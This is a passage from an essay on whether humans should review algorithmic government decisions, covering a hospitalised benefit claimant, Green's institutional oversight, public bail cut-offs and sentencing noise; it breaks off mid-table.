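Huq replies that even good judgement often relies on generalisation, and that nothing prevents an agency from giving an algorithm facts about the individual. He sees no general objection to using statistics for predictions. Governments already rely on population-wide evidence when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he asks why such evidence should be inadequate for a bail decision. A defender of individual justice could answer that a seat belt rule imposes a small burden on everyone, while detention deprives one person of liberty because of how similar people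 behaved.

He accepts that statistics may be less suitable for establishing what somebody did, and explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would normally have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

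The difference matters for deterrence. If officials punish someone only because most people like him are guilty, they would have punished him even if he had behaved well, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to behave. Huq thinks this objection applies only to a limited extent, because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions and because an algorithm can use individual evidence as well as statistics.

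The hospital case is about the past, so it falls within the exception. Suppose that 95% of people who miss the deadline have no excuse. An algorithm that refuses the woman on that basis would have refused her whether she was in intensive care or on holiday. A hospital discharge letter is individual evidence, like the friend's glance at the screen. The agency needs to consider it, but software may be able to check it as well as an official can.

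Huq is closer to Binns on deciding whether her excuse is good enough. He doesn't think machines are suitable for decisions with an ethical component, and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. But he doubts that many benefit decisions have such a component. The law often gives a closed list of relevant facts, much as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour makes a driver's speed the only fact that matters. An instruction to "drive reasonably" is more open, but he suspects that officials who apply such a standard thousands of times gradually turn it into a set of smaller rules.

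The disagreement is therefore largely about how often existing rules don't settle a case. If this happens once in ten thousand claims, an agency can automate most of its work and have a human decide the exceptions. But the agency would have to recognise those exceptions, and an algorithm may process an unprecedented case as if it were routine.

Binns also acknowledges two difficulties with his position. Individual attention has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and an agency may distribute it unevenly. If one official excuses the parent of the dying child and another does not, the agency has introduced noise. If officials reconsider only the claims of people who complain persuasively, articulate claimants get individual justice while the algorithm's decision stands for everyone else.

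### Facts outside the data

The argument from context is that human reviewers can obtain relevant information the algorithm lacks. It assumes they will use that information well enough to outweigh any new mistakes they make. Unlike the argument from individual justice, it can be disproved by counting errors.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a story by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, which Huq retells. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The system had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" checked. It seems perverse to stop people from correcting such errors if they can do it so easily.

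Huq agrees that Taylor's case is troubling but thinks it is a misleading guide to policy. A reviewer who corrects some of the algorithm's errors will also overturn some of its correct decisions, and may do more harm than good. He gives the example of American federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. But a sentence is an evaluative judgement, and a wider spread does not by itself show that sentences got worse. Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed. He also cites several more relevant studies, in which overrides by probation officers and others made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

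He then considers a narrower right, letting only people the algorithm refuses ask for a human decision. This would have protected Taylor and would cost less than reviewing every case. But he objects that the wrong people may appeal. Some will have genuine grievances, like Catherine Taylor, while others, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will have a convincing story even though the algorithm was right to refuse them. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

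A hypothetical example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers decide 80% of appeals correctly. If 60 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 90 who were rightly refused, the reviewers correct 48 errors and make 18 new ones, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 70. If only 20 of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 300 who were rightly refused, the reviewers correct 16 errors and make 60 new ones, so the number rises to 144. At 80% accuracy, appeals reduce errors only if more than one in five appellants was wrongly refused.

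Counting errors this way treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If leaving someone without income is five times as bad as paying someone who missed a form deadline, even the second set of appeals is worthwhile, since the 16 corrections count for 80 and the 60 new errors for 60. Huq is right that mistaken payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to a needier person. But an agency has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters before it can say that appeals make things worse.

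Huq would prefer to deal with missing facts by adding them to the data. On this view, if hospital stays matter, the agency should record them, and correcting one woman's claim by hand may even delay a proper repair. Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend improving an algorithm when it is biased, and this is sensible for an omission that keeps recurring. It helps less when a fact is so rare that nobody would design a form around it, and a better system next year comes too late for someone who needs money for this month's rent. Appeals can also reveal which facts are missing. Huq partly accepts this when he says that individual reviews might help to diagnose problems with the whole system.

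Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, object to the standard against which algorithms are judged. They describe human decision-making as another algorithm, subject to limited memory, fatigue and prejudice in individuals and to groupthink in committees. Since human judgement is also hard to inspect, they think officials should ask, case by case, whether software would improve on current practice. In the hospital case, this means comparing the algorithm with an actual official who has a backlog of files, not with the conscientious stranger who rescued Catherine Taylor.

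Flint, Michigan, shows the danger of returning decisions to humans without comparing their performance with the algorithm's. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer.

But the comparison should use real algorithms as well as real people. Another system in Michigan charged more than 40,000 people over unemployment benefits, billing them about five times what they had received, and 93% of the charges later proved to be wrong. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* attributes this to governments automating to save money. An agency that buys cheap software with poor data can't justify it by citing how well a carefully built system performs elsewhere. The Michigan benefits system would also fail Coglianese and Lai's test, but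 the test would have protected people only if someone had applied it before the bills went out.

Even when people have better information than the algorithm, they needn't have the final say. An official who phones the hospital can enter the dates and let the algorithm recalculate, or the woman can upload the discharge letter herself. Einhorn's study of biopsies suggested that people can be good at recording facts but poor at weighing them. The official needs the power to override the algorithm only if the system has nowhere to enter the fact or wouldn't use it.

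### A hearing from someone who can respond

The argument from dignity has two premises. The first is that people have an interest in being heard that is separate from their interest in the right result. The second is that a hearing is worthwhile only if the listener can understand what is at stake and can change the outcome. Only a human with authority over the case meets both conditions, so better data and more accurate algorithms can't answer the argument.

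*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues that in all but trivial or routine matters, people should be able to explain themselves, receive a judgement from a human, hear the reasons for it and appeal. American courts require something similar even when little is at stake. The Supreme Court has held that pupils facing a ten-day suspension must have a chance to tell their side of the story. Under an old legal principle, whoever hears a case must also decide it. This rules out having a sympathetic official take notes and pass them to a machine that makes the decision.

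Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should be subject to judgement themselves. A judge can imagine being in prison, and could in principle end up there. In a democracy, they say, citizens should be able to see a judgement as something they do to one another under rules they share. They think this has value even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

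To test how much a hearing matters, the chapter imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program search their social media for signs that they are fit to work. If the program finds any, it stops their benefits, with no appeal. Some libertarians would say that people are free to accept this offer. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such bargains, even if claimants would be better off on average, because stopping someone's benefits is so serious that a human must approve it.

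Huq replies that human decisions can be undignified too. A benefit claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. She might feel less humiliated by a machine that doesn't judge her character. He also suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. If so, the wish is "little more than an aesthetic preference" and too weak to support a right.

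Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who used it are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. This shows that people can be content with an automated process. But frequent customers may also be more likely to have disputes, and someone who dislikes eBay's process can shop elsewhere, while a woman with no income can't take her claim to another government.

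In *Noise*, Kahneman and his co-authors also discuss dignity and the cost of reducing noise. They accept that people value individual treatment, but see this as an objection to some ways of reducing noise rather than a defence of noise itself. Peter (2021), reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, thinks they are too polite to their critics. He expects that objections about cost would seem petty if organisations measured what noise costs them, though he admits that estimates of those costs are also noisy. He grants that dignity has value but ridicules the idea that it is priceless.

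Hearings are meant to respect claimants' dignity, but they take time and money that an agency could spend on other claimants. If everyone gets a three-hour hearing and the queue lasts two years, the wait will leave many claimants destitute. An agency can hold fewer hearings by granting straightforward claims automatically, which gives it more time to listen to the people it is about to refuse.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) resist comparing algorithms with flawed humans at all. They argue that the comparison leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. This is a good reason not to judge a procedure by its error rate alone, but it doesn't show that a hurried official will take those considerations into account.

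Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, thinks the existing European right has failed on every ground that people offer for it, including dignity. He would protect people's agency by other legal means instead of relying only on a human in the process. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly complains that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. A reviewer may satisfy a law that demands a human decision without ever hearing from the woman in hospital.

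Huq's observation that some claimants would rather deal with a machine is a good reason to let claimants choose, but not to refuse a hearing to those who want one. A White House document from 2022 proposed roughly this, saying that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". The choice would have to be free in practice, because an agency could make the human route so slow that nobody took it.

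### What the claimant in hospital needs

Whether the woman needs a human decision depends on what the law says about missed deadlines and on why the algorithm refused her. There are four main possibilities.

| What the law says | Why she lost her benefits | What would put it right | Does a human need to decide her case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in hospital on the day is an excuse | The agency had no record of her stay | Hospital data, or a way to submit a discharge letter | No, if the system accepts the new fact |
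| Being in hospital on the day is an excuse | Programmers left the excuse out of the code | An explanation, an appeal and a correction to the code | Yes, until somebody corrects the code |
| Any "good cause" is an excuse | The algorithm had no rule that covered her reason | A judgement about whether her reason is good enough | Yes |
| There are no excuses | She missed the deadline | A change in the law, or a power to show mercy | Only if the law gives someone that power |

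When a record is missing, better data solves the problem faster than a hearing would. Before it stops any payments, the agency could ask everyone who misses the deadline whether they were in hospital. The woman still needs an explanation, because hospital records can be wrong too and she can't correct an entry she doesn't know about.

If the programmers left out the excuse, sending the letter back through the same software will produce the same refusal. Her appeal has to go to someone who can read the law independently of the code and override the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the whole system. Both are useful in the hospital case because her appeal may expose the error, but the agency then has to search its files for everyone else who was in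 hospital and didn't appeal.

The phrase "good cause" creates a different problem. Suppose she left hospital two days before the deadline and was too weak to fill in the form. Everybody may agree on those facts and still disagree about whether they excuse her. An algorithm could predict what officials would say, but she is asking whether her excuse ought to count, and past decisions may not settle that. Binns's argument requires a human here, and Huq's exclusion of ethical decisions also supports having one. If many similar claims arrive, the agency could make a rule excusing anyone who left hospital in the week before the deadline. An algorithm could then apply that rule, but a human would still need to decide the next unfamiliar excuse.

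The argument from dignity applies to all four situations, but only when the agency intends to refuse. The woman has no complaint about dignity if software reads her discharge letter and restores her payments, but if it rejects the letter as a forgery, she has good reason to want a person who will listen to her and can reverse the decision. An agency could therefore let its algorithm grant claims without review and require a human to hear the claimant before any refusal takes effect. This would satisfy most of the argument from dignity at a fraction of the cost of hearing everyone, though it would produce more mistaken payments if officials were too easily persuaded.

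If the law allows no excuse for missing a deadline, an official can listen sympathetically to a claimant who was in hospital, but he has to refuse her, as an algorithm would, unless the law also lets him show mercy. Huq regards mercy as a discretionary act that nobody can claim as a right. Those who wrote the deadline into the law could help her by adding an exception for hospital patients, which would protect every later claimant in her position, whether a human or an algorithm applied it.

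## The case for human control of the rules rather than of single cases

Supporters of the third position argue that changing a rule helps every later claimant, whereas an override helps only one. They want people to decide whether an agency uses an algorithm at all, what the algorithm predicts, and how high a score has to be before the agency acts on it. They don't want the agency to rely on a reviewer to correct a bad tool's decisions one at a time.

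### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that humans should control the rules rather than single cases. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and sorted them by what they require of the human. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the rest require the human's input to be "meaningful".

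An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve". A policy that stresses discretion lets officials disagree with the algorithm but doesn't help them know when they should. Even a requirement that human input be meaningful works only if the reviewer can tell the algorithm's good answers from its bad ones.

Green first objects that people generally can't do this. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it. Another is workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comments on how Google bans Gmail accounts, in which he pointed out that the overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

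He also objects that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. A county might hesitate to buy software that often misjudges defendants, but feel safe buying it if a judge makes the final decision. When the software contributes to a bad decision, the county and the vendor can blame the judge. This objection depends on the claim that human review doesn't work. If a county's judges did catch most of the tool's mistakes, the county would be right to feel safer.

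Judges can also use a tool to justify their own decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 article based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes how they selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency wants a human reviewer, it must also provide evidence that this kind of review works. In the second, the public reviews the agency's case, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

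Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof. Under many existing policies, an agency makes an algorithm acceptable by adding a human reviewer. Under the proposal, a court that wanted judges to check a bail algorithm would need evidence about how judges perform when they use it, not just evidence that the algorithm performs well on its own.

### Private cut-offs and public ones

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial must predict how likely the defendant is to commit a crime and decide how much risk justifies jail. The first judgement is predictive and the second is evaluative. Judges can disagree about either, and an algorithm that supplies only a risk score settles only the prediction. If one judge jails people at a 20% risk and another waits until 30%, whether a defendant with a 25% risk goes to jail still depends on which judge hears the case.

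A public cut-off removes this disagreement by replacing many private choices with one. Somebody has to choose that cut-off before a machine can have the final say, as Kahneman wanted. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, gives detention thresholds as an example of a policy decision that looks technical. The economist Albright similarly distinguishes predictions from recommendations, because turning a prediction into a recommendation takes a value judgement, and the same prediction can support many recommendations.

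The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used by many American courts, includes a warning flag for violence. Under the City of New Orleans's published rules, the flag moves a defendant up one level on a five-level risk scale. The Arizona Judicial Branch's rules recommend the maximum release conditions for any flagged defendant, if the judge releases him. Courts in the two places can agree on how dangerous a defendant is and still treat him differently.

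A public rule removes differences between judges who apply it, but a defendant may still do better on one side of a county line than on the other. Whether that difference is noise depends on whether anyone intended it. Two electorates may have deliberately weighed liberty and safety differently, which is easier to defend than two judges in the same courthouse doing so unknowingly.

California's Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law meant to replace money bail with risk assessment, split authority between the state and its counties. Each county court would have chosen a tool from a state list and judged whether it was reliable and fair for local people. In *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019) examine the resulting tension between applying a single standard of fairness and adapting tools to local conditions. They want legislators to pay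 more attention to who has authority over which decisions.

### A bail agency chooses its cut-off

Suppose a county's bail agency handles 1,000 defendants a year. Its algorithm estimates each defendant's chance of committing a serious crime before trial and puts 400 people at 5%, 300 at 10%, 200 at 20%, 80 at 30% and 20 at 50%. Assume for now that the estimates are right, that nobody would commit more than one such crime, and that detention prevents it. The agency publishes a table of its options and holds a public vote on them.

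| Detain everyone at or above | People detained | Crimes prevented | Detained people who would have committed no serious crime | Extra detentions per extra crime prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 30% | 100 | 34 | 66 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 300 | 74 | 226 | 5 |
| 10% | 600 | 104 | 496 | 10 |

The last column compares each option with the one above it. Lowering the cut-off from 30% to 20% means detaining another 200 people to prevent another 40 crimes, or five people per crime. Lowering it again to 10% means detaining ten more people for each additional crime prevented. If the public chooses 20%, it has decided that preventing one serious crime justifies detaining five people but not ten. This is a value judgement, so improving the algorithm could not settle it.

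Now suppose the agency leaves the choice to ten judges, four of whom detain people from 20% risk and six only from 30%. If the court assigns cases at random, about 80 of the 200 people at 20% risk go to jail. Detaining them prevents 16 crimes, which is still five detentions per crime, but the county now treats equally risky people differently. The judges could improve on that ratio only if they knew something that helped them identify the more dangerous people among the 200.

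The criminologist Wheeler, in *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, does the same kind of calculation in money. If a crime costs society $10,000 on average, a 30% chance of one has an expected cost of $3,000, so detention is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The cost of detention has to include the harm to the person in jail, which is the hardest part to price.

Mayson and Stevenson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, estimated that harm by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that detention is justified only when the risk of serious crime is extremely high. Mayson and Stevenson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who meet that standard. A county that accepted these answers might set its cut-off above every group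 in the table and use the algorithm only to decide whom to supervise or help.

A county could reject the premise that an arrested person's welfare counts as much as a victim's, but it would have to do so openly. A judge who jails people at a 20% risk never has to say how he weighs the two.

The choice of what to predict matters as much as the cut-off. If the agency's algorithm predicted missed court dates, the same percentages would justify much less. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* adds that risk scores ignore how far support would reduce a person's risk. If supervision would cut a defendant's risk from 30% to 15%, the agency should compare 15% with its cut-off.

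Real agencies tend to use public rules more cautiously than the invented county does. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, advises local policymakers to draw up a grid that matches scores to conditions of release, such as a monthly check-in. The grid leaves out detention, which APPR thinks a judge should order only after a hearing. According to the guide, one study found that judges usually followed such grids and that court attendance was higher in places that used them. Because the study compared different places, the grids may not be the reason for the higher attendance.

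### Unforeseen cases and mistaken rules

Suppose the county sets its risk limit at 30%, and a defendant scores exactly 30% because he has missed two court hearings. He missed them because he was in jail in a neighbouring county, which the algorithm's data don't show. The public vote settled how much risk is too much, but the voters hadn't considered a case like his.

APPR allows for such cases by treating the grid as a starting point from which judges can depart. It also warns jurisdictions to limit the kinds of situation that count as exceptions, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule". Policymakers can foresee that someone with no criminal record who is charged with serious violence may get a very low score, and APPR's publications differ on what to do about this. The guide lets policymakers advise judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score.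 *Responsible Use of the PSA* opposes automatic increases and would leave the decision to the judge in each case. An automatic increase treats everyone with the same charge alike, including people it doesn't suit, but leaving the decision to the judge brings back some of the noise.

Green can reply that his first stage deals with part of this problem. If a decision regularly depends on circumstances that no rule can list, the agency will struggle to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and it should leave the decision to people. This reply works better when every case is unusual, as in deciding where a child should live after a family breaks down, than when 99 cases in 100 are routine.

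A mistaken rule is more dangerous than an incomplete one because it affects everybody. Suppose the algorithm estimates a 30% risk of serious crime for a group of people whose true risk is only 10%. The county then jails 80 people a year to prevent eight crimes, when it thought it was preventing 24. Ten judges who each estimated risk without the algorithm would be unlikely to make the same mistake about all 80.

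Defenders of public rules answer that correcting a rule once fixes all later cases, while retraining ten judges is slow and may not work. APPR admits that a court adopting the PSA doesn't know at first how often local people with each score will succeed on release, and it tells courts to measure this and revise their grids. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US federal agency, also wants courts to track how many defendants fall into each cell of the grid.

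But measuring outcomes reveals some mistakes more easily than others. If the algorithm underestimates risk, released defendants commit more crimes than expected and the agency finds out. If it overestimates risk, people who would have committed no crimes are kept in jail, where nobody can see how they would have behaved. An agency that revises its rule only when released people commit crimes will therefore tend to make it stricter. To find overestimates, it would have to release some people who score above the cut-off and see whether they commit crimes.

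### Whether the public really decides

Green uses local laws on police surveillance technology as a model. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, looked at 14 places, and in 13 of them such laws let the city council or a separate body approve or reject purchases. Oakland, California, has one of the strongest of these laws. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Oakland's council may approve a technology only after finding that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the plan protects civil rights, and that no alternative with lower costs would do the job.

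*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents from Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to see what happened to the public's contributions. Allegheny's child welfare agency uses an algorithm to score families when someone reports possible abuse. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in an official evaluation were professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents show that families whose records go into the algorithm took part.

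Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or a council vote. Although residents later opposed it at hearings, the council renewed it in 2020. A 2021 law requires a hearing and a vote before police adopt new surveillance technology, but it lets them go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define. Oakland did better because its council has to consider a privacy commission's advice before acting. Even there, the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from it.

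Pandey and Saxena chose the three places to show different ways public review can go wrong, so their study can't be used to estimate how often it does. Even so, it shows that Green's second objection also applies to his own proposal. If a powerless reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable, so can a hearing that changes nothing. Publishing information has the same weakness. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which studied a city's public register of algorithms, warns that listing a risk assessment without showing what it found may give people a false sense of security.

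Public review can also favour whoever is best organised. Bail bond companies stood to lose their business under California's Senate Bill 10, and they gathered enough signatures for a referendum that suspended the law before it took effect. In St. Louis, according to Lawfare, the mayor's office surprised the sponsors of a surveillance bill with a rival order that kept control with the mayor. People awaiting trial are few and unpopular. Slobogin (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, thinks that well-tested risk tools could greatly reduce jail populations, but that fear of crime and disdain for criminals are too strong for the country to abolish pretrial detention. Voters with those feelings might choose the 10% cut-off and jail 496 people a year who would have committed no serious crime.

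A constitution can prevent the worst outcomes by limiting which cut-offs voters may choose. The other defence of public review is that somebody has to choose a cut-off anyway. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that no technical system can provide democratic approval for a trade-off between values, and that using one to make the choice risks "values laundering", in which the choice looks like a neutral calculation. If the vote were cancelled, a vendor or ten judges would make the choice, and the public would find them even harder to challenge. This is a good reason to give a review body staff, access to documents and the power to say no, but it does little to justify trusting a review that lacks all three.

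### What remains for reviewers

Green's proposal lets an agency keep overrides if it can show that its reviewers improve decisions, and the agency may find that they do so only for some kinds of case. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) agrees with Green that a reviewer without the capacity or authority to contest an algorithm provides only the appearance of accountability. But it criticises governments for adopting advance assessments, registers and audits as separate fixes, and argues that oversight still needs human judgement alongside machines.

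Appeals fit this position more easily than general discretion does. A defendant can challenge the facts behind his score or argue that the agency misapplied its own rule. If several defendants lose points for hearings they missed while in another county's jail, the agency should change how it counts missed hearings and review the earlier cases.

A public cut-off also makes it easier to tell which overrides are legitimate. A judge who learns where the defendant was when he missed his hearings has private information about the defendant's risk, and can reasonably conclude that it is below 30%. But if the judge accepts the 30% figure and overrides the cut-off because he would release anyone below 50%, he is replacing the public's value judgement with his own. He may be right that the county jails too many people, but he should make that case when the agency next reviews its cut-off.

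## Whether variation between judges is always error

The error equation counts all noise as error. Michael Blastland, who reviewed *Noise* for Prospect, thinks the book withdraws much of this claim in caveats that are easy to miss. Criminal sentencing is one of the book's main examples, yet *Noise* concedes that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", which have no true value to measure errors against. Blastland asks what signal the noise is supposed to be hiding if nobody can say whether a burglar deserves three years or five.

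He accepts that it is unfair to give similar offenders different sentences, but argues that an equation about accuracy can't explain why. His objection doesn't apply to predictive judgements, so it can't be used to defend an underwriter, or a judge who is bad at predicting which defendants will miss court.

### Errors that cost more in one direction

Blastland also points to the book's concession that errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. A lift manufacturer that underestimates a lift's maximum load wastes some money, while one that overestimates it may kill people. The error equation doesn't account for that difference. He concludes that leaving people's judgements scattered could sometimes be safer than making everyone converge on a figure that may be wrong.

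Lopsided costs alone don't justify that conclusion. Suppose five underwriters misprice a policy by −40, −25, −10, +5 and +20, an average of 10 too low. Suppose also that each mistake costs its square, or five times its square if the quote is too low. The average cost is 2,410. If all five quoted their average price instead, it would fall to 500. Replacing scattered judgements with their average never raises the average cost as long as each extra unit of error, in either direction, costs at least as much as the one before.

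That condition can fail for lifts, because a collapse is a disaster whether the estimate was too high by a little or a lot. Suppose five engineers each rate one of five identical lifts whose true limit is 1,000 kg. Their estimates are 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,200 kg. If passengers fill each lift to its rating, and any lift loaded beyond its limit collapses, two lifts collapse. If the engineers all use their average of 1,020 kg instead, the mean squared error falls from 11,000 to 400, but all five lifts collapse.

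A sensible lift manufacturer would protect passengers by rating every lift at 800 kg, a rule that is deliberately biased towards caution and perfectly consistent, rather than by encouraging its engineers to disagree. If one kind of mistake is worse than another, it is therefore usually better to choose a different rule for everyone than to let judgements vary. Variation protects better only if the organisation can't tell which way its rule is likely to be wrong, and if one mistake made everywhere would be much worse than several scattered ones. An insurer that might be ruined by charging every customer the wrong price is in that position.

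### Equal treatment without a right answer

Sentencing still needs a different argument. The obvious one is that unequal treatment is unfair even when no correct answer exists. Sunstein (2020), in *Algorithms Eliminate Noise (and That Is Very Good)*, defended this view at an Oxford event. The philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a range of sentences is often acceptable, and that a severe judge and a lenient one might both stay within it. Sunstein replied that a narrow range helps, but that it is "deeply unfair" if one person gets five years and another three because they had different judges.

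The philosopher Ruth Chang objected that we can't call two decisions inconsistent until we have decided that the differences between the cases don't matter, and that this is a value judgement. A parent who forbids a teenager to stay out late during a wave of Covid, but allows it three weeks later when cases are falling, isn't being noisy. Sunstein answered that people in a noise audit judge the same file, and that a judge shouldn't give anyone a longer prison sentence because of the result of last night's football match.

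His answer deals with occasion noise, but it is less convincing about the stable differences between judges, which *Noise* says are larger. One judge may be hard on burglary because it violates people's homes, and another on fraud because it ruins pensioners. Both have reasons that don't depend on the day. A burglar can still complain that the law should take one view of burglary, but he is then asking a legislature to settle a moral disagreement, not a judge to correct a mistake.

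Equal treatment does not settle how severe a sentence should be. An algorithm that wrongly refused every claim would treat all claimants equally, but that would not justify it. Chang gave the example of judges who grant parole more readily after lunch, and suggested that their leniency then may be closer to what is right. Sunstein accepted that a noisy system could be better than one that was consistently too harsh, but he still thought it very unfair for a prisoner's freedom to depend on whether the judge had eaten lunch.

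### Federal sentencing before and after the guidelines

American federal courts have tried both approaches. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, complained in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* that judges had almost unchecked power over sentences. In one pair of cases, two men with no criminal record had cashed counterfeit cheques. One got 15 years for a cheque of $58.40, and the other got 30 days for a cheque of $35.20. Frankel wanted a commission to write rules, with numerical grades for the relevant facts where possible, and he suggested that computers might help judges think in an orderly way.

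Researchers soon ran what we would now call noise audits. In 1974, 50 federal judges from New York and nearby states read the same case reports. For one extortionist, their sentences ranged from three years with no fine to 20 years with a $65,000 fine. Arnold Kling's review of *Noise* for Econlib quotes a 1977 survey in which 47 judges given the same burglary case recommended anything from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. The judges might have been more careful with real defendants, but carelessness is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

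Congress created Frankel's commission in 1984, and its sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge calculated an offence level from 1 to 43, placed the defendant's criminal record in one of six categories, and looked up the sentencing range in a grid of 258 cells. Level 20 with little or no record, for example, gave 33 to 41 months. Judges could sentence outside the range only for circumstances that the commission had not adequately considered. The guidelines were an algorithm in Kahneman's broad sense of the word, and the range they produced was binding except in those circumstances.

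The guidelines did make judges' sentences more alike. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared judges in the same courts who handled similar caseloads. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in the first years afterwards. This is a useful improvement, but far smaller than one might expect from the surveys. Comparing averages also misses any change in pattern noise.

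The same figures suggest that sentences grew longer. If 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence, the average was about 29 months, whereas 3.9 months at 11% implies about 35. Time served rose by more than this, because the 1984 law also abolished parole and so prisoners served more of their sentences. In a letter in *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a psychologist objects to Kahneman that common minimum sentences may have increased equality but also filled the prisons. The guidelines were not the only cause, since Congress passed harsh minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, but consistency did nothing to restrain the increase.

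Stith and José Cabranes, a federal judge, attacked the guidelines in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They thought the grid replaced moral judgement with arithmetic and made judges treat different offenders as if they were alike. They also argued it moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges and so influence which cell applies. If two prosecutors charge the same conduct differently, the defendants get unequal sentences even when the judges follow the grid exactly, and comparing judges won't reveal the inequality.

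Federal sentencing for crack cocaine shows how much damage a consistent rule can do. Under the 1986 law, five grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder cocaine. The commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into the guidelines, and judges had to use it even if they thought it indefensible. Most federal crack defendants were Black, so the rule had a discriminatory effect no matter how evenly judges applied it.

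In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges rather than juries found facts that raised the sentence. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines advisory, which gave the final say back to the judge. Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. Before *Booker*, a defendant who drew a relatively harsh judge received a sentence about 2.8 months longer than one who drew an average judge. Afterwards, the gap was nearly six months. Ryan Scott (2010) studied ten federal judges in Boston and found that, in cases without a mandatory minimum after *Booker*, the two most severe gave average sentences of at least 51.4 months, while the three most lenient averaged 25.5 months or less.

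Some of that extra variation came from judges who disagreed with a bad rule. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could give a shorter sentence because they disagreed with the crack ratio, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1. A judge who gave shorter crack sentences in 2008 added to the measured disparity, but she was also moving in the direction Congress would soon take. However, defendants whose judges kept to the old ratio did not benefit. The crack ratio also doesn't explain why someone convicted of fraud should serve twice as long in one Boston courtroom as in another.

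### Several chances or only one

Disagreement among employers may help someone looking for work, because she can apply to several. A defendant has only one judge, so he gains no protection from a more lenient judge in the same court.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all adopt one algorithm that wrongly rejects good candidates only 20% of the time, each employer makes better decisions. But the algorithm gives all five the same answer, so her chance of being rejected everywhere is now 20%, about 80 times as high.

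| Who screens the candidate | Chance that a given employer wrongly rejects her | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
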